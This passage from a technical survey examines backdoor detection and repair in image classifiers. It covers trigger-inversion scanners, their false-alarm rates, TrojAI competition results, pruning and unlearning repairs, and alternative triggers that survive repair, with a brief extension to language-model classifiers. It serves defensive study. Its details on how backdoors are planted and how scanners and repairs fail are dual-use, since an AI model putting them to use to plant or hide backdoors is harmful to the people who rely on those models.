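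Forgetting is never complete, so some natural patterns survive. UMA filters them out by testing the recovered pattern on a clean model, which it obtains through rough retraining. A pattern that exploits ordinary features of the data tends to work on other models too, as results on the eight CIFAR-10 networks in the study by Tao and colleagues suggest, but a planted trigger shouldn't. UMA flags a model only if a class has an unusually high anomaly index and its pattern transfers poorly.

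Zhao and colleagues tested UMA on 700 clean and 1,000 backdoored models, covering seven attacks, six network designs and four datasets. UMA reached an AUC of 91% and an average accuracy of 86.6%. Four other scanners, including K-Arm and ABS with EX-RAY, averaged an AUC of 59.1%. Many of the attacks use complex triggers or training that mixes backdoor features with ordinary ones, so the gap would probably be smaller for plain patches. UMA also needs a lot of computation, because it retrains a copy of the model for every class before any search begins.

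Lukas and Kerschbaum compare the suspect model with a single repaired copy. They make the copy by fine-tuning the model on trusted images while pushing its internal features as far as possible from those of the original. They then search for patterns to which the original is more sensitive than the copy. Both networks remain vulnerable to similar accidental patterns, so the comparison cancels these out, but a planted trigger stands out because the repair has weakened it. The method fails if the backdoor survives the repair, which an attacker can achieve by poisoning more of the training data, but Lukas and Kerschbaum find that such heavy poisoning also makes the backdoor easier to detect.

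### Steering the search away from class features

Instead of altering the model, class subspace orthogonalization adds a penalty to the search. *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization* motivates it with a linear classifier whose weights $w_k$ for a clean class $k$ are a weighted sum of that class's training images. For the target class $t$, the sum also contains a triggered image $b$. Suppose the defender looks for the input $y$ of length 1 with the highest score $w_k\cdot y$, but allows only inputs at right angles to every training image of class $k$. Then

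$$\max_y\, w_k\cdot y=0\ \text{ for a clean class},\qquad \max_y\, w_t\cdot y=\lVert b_\perp\rVert>0\ \text{ for the target}$$

where $b_\perp$ is the part of the weighted triggered image that the target's own training images can't reproduce. Every clean class drops to zero, however distinctive it is, and only the backdoor remains.

Real networks aren't linear and the defender doesn't have the training set, so the practical version only approximates this. With ten clean images per class, it learns a mask $v_t$ over the internal features that class $t$ needs, much as BTI-DBF does, but separately for each class. During the search, a penalty discourages triggered images $\tilde{x}$ whose features point in the same direction as the class's own:

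$$C_t(\tilde{x})=\operatorname*{mean}_{x\in X_t}\,\max\Big(0,\;\cos\big(A(\tilde{x}),\,v_t\odot A(x)\big)\Big)$$

The cosine is 1 when two feature vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Taking the maximum with 0 means that vectors pointing in opposite directions add no penalty.

The team added the penalty to Neural Cleanse, MM-BD and PT-RED, which looks for faint patterns that an attacker adds to the pixel values. They scanned ten clean models per dataset five times each. The table shows the share of these scans that raised a false alarm, without and with the penalty.

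| Scanner | CIFAR-10 | Traffic signs | TinyImageNet, 40 classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | 28% → 30% | 38% → 26% | 90% → 72% |
| PT-RED | 38% → 28% | 58% → 34% | 0% → 0% |
| MM-BD | 14% → 4% | 24% → 14% | 22% → 12% |

The gains are uneven. Neural Cleanse did not improve on CIFAR-10, and on TinyImageNet it still raised a false alarm in 72% of the scans. Scanning the same ten models repeatedly also gives less information than scanning fifty different ones. Two scanners without the penalty did badly on the clean CIFAR-10 models. BTI-DBF flagged all of them, and UNICORN raised a false alarm in 48% of the scans, although it had flagged only one clean model in 20 in its own team's test.

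The penalty also helped to find backdoors, which the team made as faint as possible by using the lowest poisoning rate at which the attack still worked. For a patch that affects one class of CIFAR-10 images, MM-BD's detection rate rose from 66% to 96%. For a warp that affects one class, it rose only from 0% to 20%. In a test like the one with pieces of a dog, the attacker blended random crops of a dog's face into the poisoned images. MM-BD with the penalty still detected between 90% and 100% of these attacks, possibly because the network's internal features for the crops only partly overlap with those for dogs in real photographs. *CSO-LLM* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) extends the penalty to language models, where words such as "magnificent" cause the same confusion in a sentiment classifier as antlers do in an image classifier.

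### False alarm or real weakness?

Whether a natural trigger counts as an error depends on what the defender wants to know. If they want to know whether somebody tampered with the model, the antler is a false alarm. Liu and colleagues take this view in *EX-RAY*. Any model that distinguishes juncos from hummingbirds may confuse them when a beak appears in the wrong place, and they don't think its creators should be blamed for that. They would discard a model with a planted backdoor, but cautiously keep using one with natural triggers. They also suggest that publishers list how similar a model's classes are, so that buyers know which confusions to expect.

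The antler is a real weakness in the sense that an attacker can exploit it. Tao and colleagues compare it to a bug in ordinary software, which is dangerous whether or not a programmer put it there deliberately. An attacker can find a natural trigger with only the published model and a few images, without poisoning anything. Several researchers worked on both of the disagreeing studies.

Someone who planted a trigger already knows it and can expect it to work almost every time, while an outsider has to search for a natural one, and a patch found this way may work 75% to 95% of the time. But defenses against planted triggers do little against natural ones. STRIP, which mixes a suspicious image with others and checks whether the prediction stays the same, kept its miss rate below 20% for natural patches on only 3 of 20 ImageNet models. Pruning neurons that are inactive on clean images barely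 helped either. Retraining a CIFAR-10 model on freshly generated natural patches worked better, cutting the success rate of patch triggers from 95% to 27% while lowering accuracy from 93.07% to 91.04%.

A planted backdoor is therefore a reason for a buyer to distrust the supplier and everything else from the same source. A natural trigger gives no reason to distrust the supplier, but it still matters if strangers can put stickers in front of the camera.

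### What false alarms cost when backdoors are rare

For a buyer concerned with tampering, most alarms are false when backdoors are rare, as in the earlier example of 10 backdoored models among 1,000 and a scanner that detects 90% of backdoored models and wrongly flags 5% of clean ones. If $p$ is the share of backdoored models, the probability that a flagged model really has a backdoor is

$$\frac{p\cdot\text{TPR}}{p\cdot\text{TPR}+(1-p)\cdot\text{FPR}}=\frac{0.01\times0.9}{0.01\times0.9+0.99\times0.05}\approx 15\%$$

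where TPR and FPR are the true and false positive rates. In a test collection where half of the models have a backdoor, the same scanner would be right in about 95% of its alarms. For half of the alarms to be genuine among the 1,000 models, the false positive rate would have to fall to 0.9%.

At the rates reported for polygon triggers in the second TrojAI round, ABS alone would find about 9 of the 10 backdoored models and flag 391 clean ones. With EX-RAY added, it would find about 7 and flag 34. The buyer would miss about two more backdoors but avoid more than 350 investigations of clean models. About five out of six alarms would still be false.

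If a scanner flags a clean model, a second scanner that also searches for small patterns is likely to find the same antler, because natural triggers are a property of the model. If the two scanners made independent mistakes at the rates in the first example, running the second on the models flagged by the first would leave only two or three clean models flagged and still find 8 of the 10 backdoored ones. A useful second test therefore has to use different evidence, such as the internal features that EX-RAY compares or the weights of the last layer.

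## How well do these scanners perform on unfamiliar models?

Most results so far come from the people who built the scanner. They choose which triggers to plant, which networks to train and where to set the threshold, and these choices tend to favour their method. For example, Liu and colleagues matched the maximum mask size in ABS to the triggers they had planted, and UNICORN's developers found the best limit for their mask by comparing its results with triggers they already knew. A buyer doesn't know the trigger, so can't set these limits the same way.

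Choosing the threshold after seeing the results also makes a scanner look better than it is. Suppose a scanner gives random scores to 20 clean and 20 backdoored models, and its developers pick the threshold that best separates the two groups. On average, they will measure an accuracy of 59%, although the scanner would get 50% on new models. With 100 models in each group, the average is still 54%. Trying several versions of the search and reporting the best one raises the measured accuracy further.

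### When other teams run the same scanner

Neural Cleanse, ABS, TABOR and UNICORN all did worse when other teams ran them than in their developers' own tests. The tests used different models, triggers and measures, so the gaps don't show exactly how much the developers overstated their results. Most of the outside teams were presenting their own methods and had little reason to tune the older scanners carefully. Qiu and colleagues' results are the most informative because they were evaluating defences rather than proposing one. In their tests, ordinary changes to the network, the dataset or the share of poisoned images could make Neural Cleanse and ABS fail. They warn that using a defence under the wrong conditions can lead to false conclusions about a model's safety.

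Results also depend on the settings, and different teams use the name "Neural Cleanse" for different procedures. *Poison-then-Hide* (2026) tests its attack on pretrained image models against a version that runs for at most 300 steps per class. That version gives the mask size a fixed weight of 0.02, adds a small penalty for differences between neighbouring pixels, and stops once the model's average confidence in the target label reaches 99%. The original procedure keeps adjusting the weight, so the mask keeps shrinking after the search first finds a working pattern. With a fixed weight and an early stop, the search can end at that first pattern. If this happens for the attacker's label, its mask may be no smaller than the others, in which case the outlier test will miss it.

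The original version might still catch a backdoor that this one misses. Researchers who publish attacks benefit when a scanner fails, as its developers do when it succeeds. Neural Cleanse can return different patterns from different random starts, so a single run is weak evidence either way, whatever the settings.

### The hidden models of the TrojAI programme

The TrojAI competition removed some of these problems by hiding the test answers from the teams. According to Reese and colleagues, the programme produced 19,264 models for images, text and other tasks, about half of them backdoored. Each round normally had a public set of training models with the answers, a hidden test set, and a second hidden set to check whether teams had adapted their scanners to the first. Teams submitted their scanners as software packages, and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) ran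 them on its own machines without internet access, so the teams couldn't inspect a recovered pattern by eye and overrule the scanner.

The image models classified synthetic traffic signs placed in front of street scenes. The triggers were coloured polygons or photo filters, and many worked only on one class of sign. To limit a trigger to one class, NIST also put the polygon on signs of other classes but kept the correct labels, so that the network learned to ignore it there. Some polygons worked only in a certain part of the image or in a certain colour.

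In other ways the models were easier to scan than a model from an unknown source would be. NIST tried to make them accurate and resistant to adversarial examples, since scanners often flagged ordinary classification errors as backdoors. Teams also had at least 1,000 labelled models in each of the first four rounds, built in the same way as the hidden ones, which they could use to set thresholds or train a classifier. A buyer with one suspicious model has no such collection. For the scanner based on the search by Hu and colleagues, accuracy rose by about 10% for every tenfold increase in training models.

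The competition first ranked scanners by cross-entropy. Let $p$ be the probability that the scanner gives for a backdoor, and let $y$ be 1 if the model has one and 0 if it doesn't. The loss for that model is

$$-\big[y\ln p+(1-y)\ln(1-p)\big]$$

and the score is the average over all models, with lower scores better. A scanner that always answers 50% scores $\ln 2$, or 0.69. A scanner that is always 90% confident and right 90% of the time scores 0.33.

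This measure heavily penalizes overconfidence. A scanner that is right on 85% of the models and always reports 99.9% confidence scores 1.04, which is worse than always reporting 50%. With the same verdicts at 90% confidence, it scores 0.43. Teams soon learned to keep their probabilities away from 0 and 1, and the programme later made AUC its main measure because it depends only on how the scanner ranks the models.

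The table shows the trigger inversion results that Reese and colleagues list for the image classification rounds. Each cell gives the AUC and then the cross-entropy, and a dash means they list no inversion result for that team. The Purdue group built K-Arm and EX-RAY. The SRI group's work includes the search by Hu and colleagues, and the third team came from Indiana University Bloomington.

| Round | Hidden test models | Purdue | SRI | Indiana |
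|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2020 | 100 | 0.91 / 0.30 | – | – |
| August 2020 | 144 | 0.91 / 0.34 | 0.88 / 0.47 | 0.71 / 6.19 |
| December 2020 | 288 | 0.92 / 0.32 | 0.91 / 0.37 | 0.65 / 1.54 |
| February 2021 | 288 | 0.90 / 0.32 | 0.93 / 0.34 | 0.61 / 1.35 |
| September 2022 | 216 | – | 0.86 / 0.48 | – |

The best AUC stayed between 0.91 and 0.93 in the first four rounds, although the models became harder to scan. This agrees with the accuracy of about 90% in K-Arm's own evaluation on the public models. The differences between the leading teams are small. With 288 models, an AUC near 0.9 has a margin of error of about ±0.035, so the gap between 0.93 and 0.90 in February 2021 could be chance.

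Indiana's score of 6.19 in August 2020 is far worse than a scanner would get by always answering 50%, although Indiana's scanner ranked models better than chance, with an AUC of 0.71. It was probably extremely confident in some wrong answers. A scanner would score about 6.1 if it gave the true answer a one-in-a-trillion chance on 22% of the models and was certain and right on the rest.

A scanner with an AUC of 0.91 can also miss many backdoored models when a buyer can tolerate few false alarms. If the scores of clean and backdoored models followed bell curves of equal width, the scanner would catch about 60% of backdoored models while flagging 5% of clean ones. At an AUC of 0.86 it would catch about 45%, and at 0.61 about 11%. Even at 0.91, most alarms would be false if backdoors were rare.

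### Moving a scanner to another round

The hidden models resembled the public ones, so the competition scores don't show how well a scanner works on a different collection. NIST's evaluators tested this by running scanners from the August 2020, December 2020 and February 2021 rounds on the models from the other two rounds. The Purdue group's August entries did well in their own round, generalized only slightly to the December models and did poorly on the February ones. The December entries from a team at the chip designer ARM and the University of California San Diego did well in their own round and poorly on the models from the other two. By February 2021 the Purdue group had entries that worked well on the February and August models and reasonably well on the December ones.

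All three rounds used synthetic traffic signs, so the changes between them are modest compared with a move from traffic signs to medical scans. The evaluators scored the scanners by cross-entropy, so some of the failures may come from poorly calibrated probabilities rather than poor ranking of the models. A user could correct the calibration with a few labelled models from the new collection, if any were available.

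The evaluators also found overfitting within a single round. Three early entries by the Purdue group in February 2021 scored very well on the public training models but poorly on both hidden sets. Later entries did worse on the public models and better on the hidden ones. The teams examined did about equally well on the two hidden sets, so there was no sign that they had learned about the test models through repeated submissions.

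Reese and colleagues conclude that inversion methods assume a trigger that is consistent and small in the network's features. They also say the methods need careful tuning and can struggle when several triggers lead to one label or when a trigger looks like ordinary image content. They recommend combining inversion with other kinds of detection. Evaluators tested a combination of all teams' best entries, including methods other than inversion, by training another model on the entries' scores. For the February 2021 models, this lowered the cross-entropy from 0.322 for the best single entry to 0.228. For the August 2020 models it didn't help, as the combination scored 0.334 and the best single entry 0.324. Training the combination again requires labelled models.

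### Newer networks and other settings

In February 2021, network design changed the best scanners' accuracy by only about half a percentage point on average. The September 2022 round included vision transformers, which cut an image into small squares and relate them to one another with a technique borrowed from language models. The table shows accuracy by design for the three teams whose results varied most. ICSI is the International Computer Science Institute, and MobileNet v2 is a small network for phones.

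| Team | MobileNet v2 | ResNet-50 | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICSI | 77% | 88% | 83% |
| Indiana | 67% | 95% | 77% |
| SRI | 84% | 83% | 76% |

All three teams did worse on vision transformers than on ResNet-50, though SRI's gap is within the margin of error, and the other two did even worse on MobileNet. The entries also include methods that analyse weights, ICSI's speciality, so the table is only indirect evidence about trigger inversion. Scanners in this round were less accurate on models with fewer than 15 classes (76%) than on models with more (87%). They also did much worse on backdoored models whose trigger wasn't a photo filter, which suggests that small local triggers were harder for teams that had filtered examples to train on.

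*DF-LoGiT* (2026), which introduces a backdoor attack, tests Neural Cleanse directly on a vision transformer. The search first returned patterns covering the whole image for every label it scanned. After the team limited the patterns' size, it flagged the wrong label, with an anomaly index of 3.05. The pattern for that label worked on only 0.03% of images, so a defender who checked its success rate would have dismissed the alarm but still missed the backdoor. This single test, run by the attack's own developers, can't show whether the network design or the attack caused the failure.

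NIST's evaluators also measured how much a scanner depends on its own settings, mainly for object detectors, which locate several objects in an image. They took a strong entry from ICSI that used a set of small decision trees to turn measurements of a model into a verdict. They changed one training setting at a time, tried 128 values for each, and ran the retrained scanner on 119 models. Varying the number of measurements each tree could consider flipped 21% of the verdicts, varying the learning rate flipped 10%, and varying the minimum size of a tree's final groups flipped 1%. The leading Purdue entry was also sensitive to its learning rate. A user who retrains a scanner for a new collection of models therefore has to choose these values again, and a poor choice can change many verdicts.

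### Thirty public models

All of these tests use models with a known history. Liu and colleagues also ran ABS on 30 models published by other people, and two stood out. The recovered pattern sent 88% of the test images to one label in a model that estimates a person's age, and 86% in a model that predicts gender.

Nobody could tell whether these two models had a backdoor. Their rates fall in the narrow gap between those of the clean and backdoored models in ABS's CIFAR-10 tests. The age model's rate equals the threshold in the released code, and the gender model's is just below it. But the natural patches that Tao and colleagues later found in clean CIFAR-10 models worked about as often on average, so such rates are ordinary for a clean model, at least on that dataset.

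The gender result is even harder to interpret if the model has only two labels. If the count included images that already had the target label, a pattern with no effect would score about 50%. The two classes also share most of their features, so a small natural pattern may be enough to change the model's prediction from one to the other.

A defender could test the recovered pattern on other age models trained on similar photographs. If it worked on them too, it would probably be a natural trigger. If it didn't, a backdoor would be more likely, but the pattern could still be an accident of that one network. To settle the question, the defender would need the original training data and a reliable record of how the publisher trained the model.

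## Is the recovered pattern the attacker's trigger, and does it matter?

Wang and colleagues planted the backdoors in six models themselves, so they could compare each recovered pattern with the planted trigger, which nobody could do for the public age and gender models. They compared the two patterns' size, position and effect, and checked whether both activate the same neurons.

| Model | Planted trigger | Recovered trigger | Recovered / planted | Neuron overlap |
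|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 16 | 12.0 | 75% | 0.81 |
| GTSRB | 16 | 14.7 | 92% | 0.89 |
| YouTube Face | 25 | 22.8 | 91% | 0.58 |
| PubFig | 576 | 171 | 30% | 0.78 |
| Trojan Square | 3,481 | 311 | 9% | 0.10 |
| Trojan Watermark | 3,598 | 574 | 16% | 0.12 |

The sizes are mask norms. For the last column, the team ranked the neurons in the second-to-last layer by how much adding a trigger to an image increased their activation, and took the top 1% for each trigger. The overlap is the number of neurons on both lists divided by the number on at least one. An overlap of 0.89 means the two lists share about 94% of their neurons, and an overlap of 0.10 means they share about 19%.

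In the first four models, which the team had backdoored by poisoning the training data, the recovered trigger appeared in the same corner as the planted white square. It lacked some of the square's pixels on MNIST and PubFig, and in the colour models many of its pixels weren't white. In the two Trojan Attack models, the recovered trigger looked different from the planted one and appeared elsewhere in the image. The recovered triggers were still generally at least as effective as the planted ones. They worked on more than 97.5% of images in every model, and the planted ones worked on more than 97.0%.

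### Why the two patterns differ

Wang and colleagues give two reasons why the recovered pattern can differ from the attacker's trigger. First, the model learns the trigger only approximately. Every training image has either the whole white square and the target label, or no square and the correct label. No image shows three quarters of a square, or a yellowish one, with the correct label, so nothing in training teaches the network to ignore these variants. The pattern that activates the backdoor most effectively may therefore differ slightly from the one the attacker used.

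The second reason is the size penalty $\lambda|m|$, which falls by $\lambda$ when the search removes a fully covered pixel. If $\lambda$ is 0.01, removing such a pixel lowers the total objective whenever it raises the cross-entropy by less than 0.01. Many pixels meet this condition if the network recognises a 24×24 square from part of its area. The penalty depends only on the mask, so it can't explain the changed colours, which must come from the network's tolerance for other colours.

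The recovered pattern probably differs more from the attacker's trigger in the Trojan Attack models because tying the trigger to one chosen neuron also affects other neurons. Wang and colleagues suggest that this lets a wider range of patterns activate the backdoor, and that their search returns the smallest of them. They didn't test this explanation separately, but the low neuron overlap fits it.

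### Repairing the model with the recovered trigger

A defender who only wants to repair the model doesn't need an exact copy of the trigger. Wang and colleagues tried two kinds of repair, and differences between the recovered pattern and the attacker's trigger mattered much more for one than for the other.

The first was pruning, which meant setting to zero the output of the neurons that responded most to the recovered trigger, starting at the top of the ranking, until the recovered trigger no longer worked. On traffic signs, pruning 30% of the second-to-last layer reduced the planted trigger's success to nearly 0% and accuracy by about five percentage points. The top 1% of neurons had been enough to keep the backdoor working, but others could take over when the team removed them. On YouTube Face, the same layer has only 160 neurons, which serve both ordinary recognition and the backdoor,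 and accuracy fell from 97.55% to 81.4%. Pruning the last convolutional layer instead reduced the attack's success to less than 1% on all four poisoned models, and accuracy fell by less than 0.8 percentage points.

On Trojan Square, pruning 30% of the neurons reduced the recovered trigger's success rate to 10.1%, but the planted trigger still worked 87.3% of the time. A defender can measure only the recovered trigger, so they would have concluded that the pruning had mostly removed the backdoor.

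The second repair, called unlearning, retrains the model. The team took 10% of the training images (all of them for PubFig), stamped the recovered trigger on a fifth of this sample, kept the correct labels, and trained the model for one pass. The table shows how often the planted trigger worked before and after. The last two columns show the results when the retraining used the planted trigger instead of the recovered one, and when it used only clean images.

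| Model | Before | Recovered trigger | Planted trigger | Clean images only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.90% | 0.57% | 0.29% | 93.37% |
| GTSRB | 97.40% | 0.14% | 0.19% | 95.69% |
| YouTube Face | 97.20% | 6.70% | 0.00% | 95.10% |
| PubFig | 97.03% | 6.09% | 1.41% | 93.30% |
| Trojan Square | 99.90% | 3.70% | 0.00% | 10.91% |
| Trojan Watermark | 97.60% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% |

Retraining with the recovered trigger brought the planted trigger's success rate below 7% in all six models. The largest loss of accuracy was 3.6 points, on traffic signs. In the poisoned models, retraining on clean images alone barely weakened the backdoor, so the recovered trigger was responsible for the repair. In the Trojan Attack models, clean images accounted for most or all of the reduction, so those two results don't show that the recovered trigger was a good substitute. Retraining can also adjust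 every weight, whereas pruning removes only the neurons selected using the recovered trigger.

### A family of triggers

Other experiments found that a single recovered trigger can be a much less reliable basis for repair. In *Defending Neural Backdoors via Generative Distribution Modeling*, Qiao, Yang and Li (2019) planted 3×3 triggers in CIFAR-10 models and repeated the search with different random seeds. The recovered triggers varied widely, forming a continuous set around the planted one, and many worked better than the planted one.

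The team then retrained each model on one recovered trigger. Across 51 black-and-white patterns, the planted triggers worked 92.3% to 99.8% of the time before retraining and 2.4% to 51.4% of the time afterwards. Wang and colleagues had seen the success rate fall below 4.2% in a similar test with randomly coloured squares. The comparison isn't exact, because Qiao's team used its own simplified version of the search, which optimised the pixels of one small patch, and put the triggers at random positions.

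Their solution was to retrain on the whole set. They trained several generators, each of which turns random noise $z$ into a trigger $G(z)$, to minimise

$$\max\big(0,\;\beta-F(G(z))\big)-\alpha\,\hat H(G)$$

Here $F$ is the average probability that the model gives the target label when the trigger is on an image, and $\hat H(G)$ is an estimate of how varied the generator's triggers are. Once the triggers reach the required strength $\beta$, the first term disappears and the second rewards variety. Retraining on fresh triggers from a generator reduced the planted trigger's success rate to between 1.2% and 5.9%. The defender must know the trigger's approximate size, and the tests covered only very small patches. Like repeating the search and repair for several planted triggers, this method deals with multiple triggers, but here they all come from a single planted one.

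The substitutes can also look nothing like the original trigger. In *Poisoned classifiers are not only backdoored, they are fundamentally broken*, Sun, Agarwal and Kolter (2020) smoothed a backdoored classifier with noise and a denoiser, as SmoothInv later did, and strongly altered images to change its prediction. A person then picked out suspicious areas in the altered images and turned them into new patches. On ImageNet models with two or five classes and three kinds of attack, the best new patch beat the planted trigger in all six comparisons. In a five-class model poisoned as in *BadNets*, the best new patch worked on 89.2% of images and the planted trigger on 72.6%. The test sets had only 50 or 200 images, and the comparisons favour the new patches because they use the best of several.

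Sun and colleagues also checked whether such patches work on clean models. Five people with basic knowledge of machine learning used the method on 50 models from a trial round of the TrojAI competition. Their patches worked on 97% of images in the backdoored models and 6% in the clean ones, so they exploited something the poisoning had created. The team concludes that a planted backdoor isn't secret, because anyone with the model can find a pattern that controls it.

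### The backdoor region

*Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (2026) offers a general account of why one planted trigger has many substitutes. Let $\varphi(x)$ be the network's internal features for an image and $g$ the final layer, which turns features into a label. The backdoor region is the set of features that lead to the target label:

$$R_t=\{z : g(z)=y_t\}$$

An alternative trigger is any other change to images that usually moves their features into this region. The network reduces thousands of pixel values to 512 features, so many different images must have the same or nearly the same features. If the reduction were linear, a 32×32 colour image could change in at least 2,560 independent ways without affecting any feature.

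To locate the backdoor, the researchers average the features of clean images and of the same images with the planted trigger. The difference between the averages, scaled to length 1, is the backdoor direction $d$. If $w_t$ is the final layer's set of weights for the target label, moving the features a distance $s$ along $d$ changes the target's logit as follows:

$$w_t\cdot\big(\varphi(x)+s\,d\big)=w_t\cdot\varphi(x)+s\,(w_t\cdot d)$$

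If $w_t\cdot d$ is 2 and $s$ is 5, the logit rises by 10, whichever pixels caused the move. In one test on 100 CIFAR-10 images, the average probability of the target label rose from about 7% to 90% when the features moved 60% as far as the planted trigger would move them, and to nearly 100% when they moved the full distance.

This explains how different patterns could share one backdoor, but clean models have similar directions. Moving along $w_t$ raises the logit of label $t$ in any network. The region as defined also contains the features of ordinary images of the target class. The definition therefore doesn't distinguish a pattern that uses the backdoor from one that imitates the class or from an adversarial example.

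The experiments covered CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and a 200-class part of ImageNet, with two network designs. The triggers were a patch, a blended picture, a warp and input-dependent patterns. For each image, the researchers searched for a faint change that raised the target's probability and moved the features along $d$. With changes of up to 32/255 per colour value, this succeeded on 63% to 100% of images. On CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, the same search without $d$ did about as well. The planted warp in that network worked only 60% of the time, but the search succeeded on every image, so at least some of its success may be unrelated to the backdoor.

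### Does removing one trigger close the region?

The researchers then repaired the models and searched again. On CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, after a repair method from the *BAN* team was applied, the planted triggers worked on 9% to 21% of images and the new changes worked on 74% to 87%. After a second method, which retrains the model to match a clean one, the planted triggers worked on 8% to 10% and the new changes on 63% to 85%.

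They also retrained models on correctly labelled images that carried the alternative triggers. A new search on the retrained models succeeded on 95% to 99% of CIFAR-10 images for the patch, the blended picture and the warp, even with a smaller limit of 8/255 per colour value. For the input-dependent backdoor on ResNet-18, the rate was only 10%.

These results are weaker evidence of a surviving backdoor than they appear, because the search changed each image separately, and ordinary networks are also vulnerable to such adversarial examples. The researchers didn't run the new search on clean models. They tested those models only with the planted triggers, which worked no better than chance. The high success rates after repair therefore combine whatever remained of the backdoor with the weakness that any such network has.

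Zhu, Liang and Wu (2024), in *Breaking the False Sense of Security in Backdoor Defense through Re-Activation Attack*, did compare repaired models with clean ones. They searched for a small change to the planted trigger, the same for every image, that would make it work again after repair. Averaged over four combinations of network and dataset, the altered triggers worked on 79% of images in repaired models and 62% in clean ones. On CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18, the rates were 94% and 85%. Repaired models are therefore more vulnerable than clean ones, but most of the success rate also occurs in clean models.

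The team also measured how much of the backdoor remained inside the network. For each layer $l$, let $S_l(D,A)$ be the similarity between the repaired model's and the backdoored model's activations on triggered images, in the neurons most involved in the backdoor, and $S_l(C,A)$ the same for a clean model. Their coefficient averages over the $N$ layers:

$$\rho=\frac1N\sum_{l}\frac{S_l(D,A)-S_l(C,A)}{1-S_l(C,A)}$$

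A coefficient of 0 means the repaired model resembles a clean one, and 1 means it still resembles the backdoored one. The coefficient stayed well above 0 after repair, even where the planted trigger had almost stopped working. In most cases, models with higher coefficients were also easier to attack again.

Neural Cleanse, one of the repair methods in this study, reduced the planted trigger's success rate to below 3% in three of seven CIFAR-10 models, but altered triggers then worked on 92% to 97% of images. In the other four models, the planted trigger's success rate was identical to two decimal places before and after the defence, presumably because Neural Cleanse found no backdoor and didn't retrain them.

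### Using a recovered pattern as evidence

Investigators can infer more from the recovered pattern about the target label than about the trigger's appearance. The pattern's size suggests only a minimum size for the trigger, and for the Trojan Attack models its size and position were both very different from the real trigger's. Investigators usually don't know which kind of attack produced the model, and a clean model can also produce a small pattern.

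After a repair, the defender should run the search again, because the repair can disable the recovered trigger but leave the planted one working. Running the same search on a comparable clean model would show how often a recovered pattern can be expected to succeed without any backdoor.

Because of this mismatch, someone searching stored camera images for past attacks with the pattern recovered from Trojan Square would look for the wrong shape in the wrong place. Wang and colleagues instead flag images that strongly activate the neurons associated with the recovered trigger. With a threshold that wrongly flagged 5% of clean images, this filter missed fewer than 1.7% of triggered images in each of the four poisoned models. In the two Trojan Attack models, it missed 4.3% and 28.5%.
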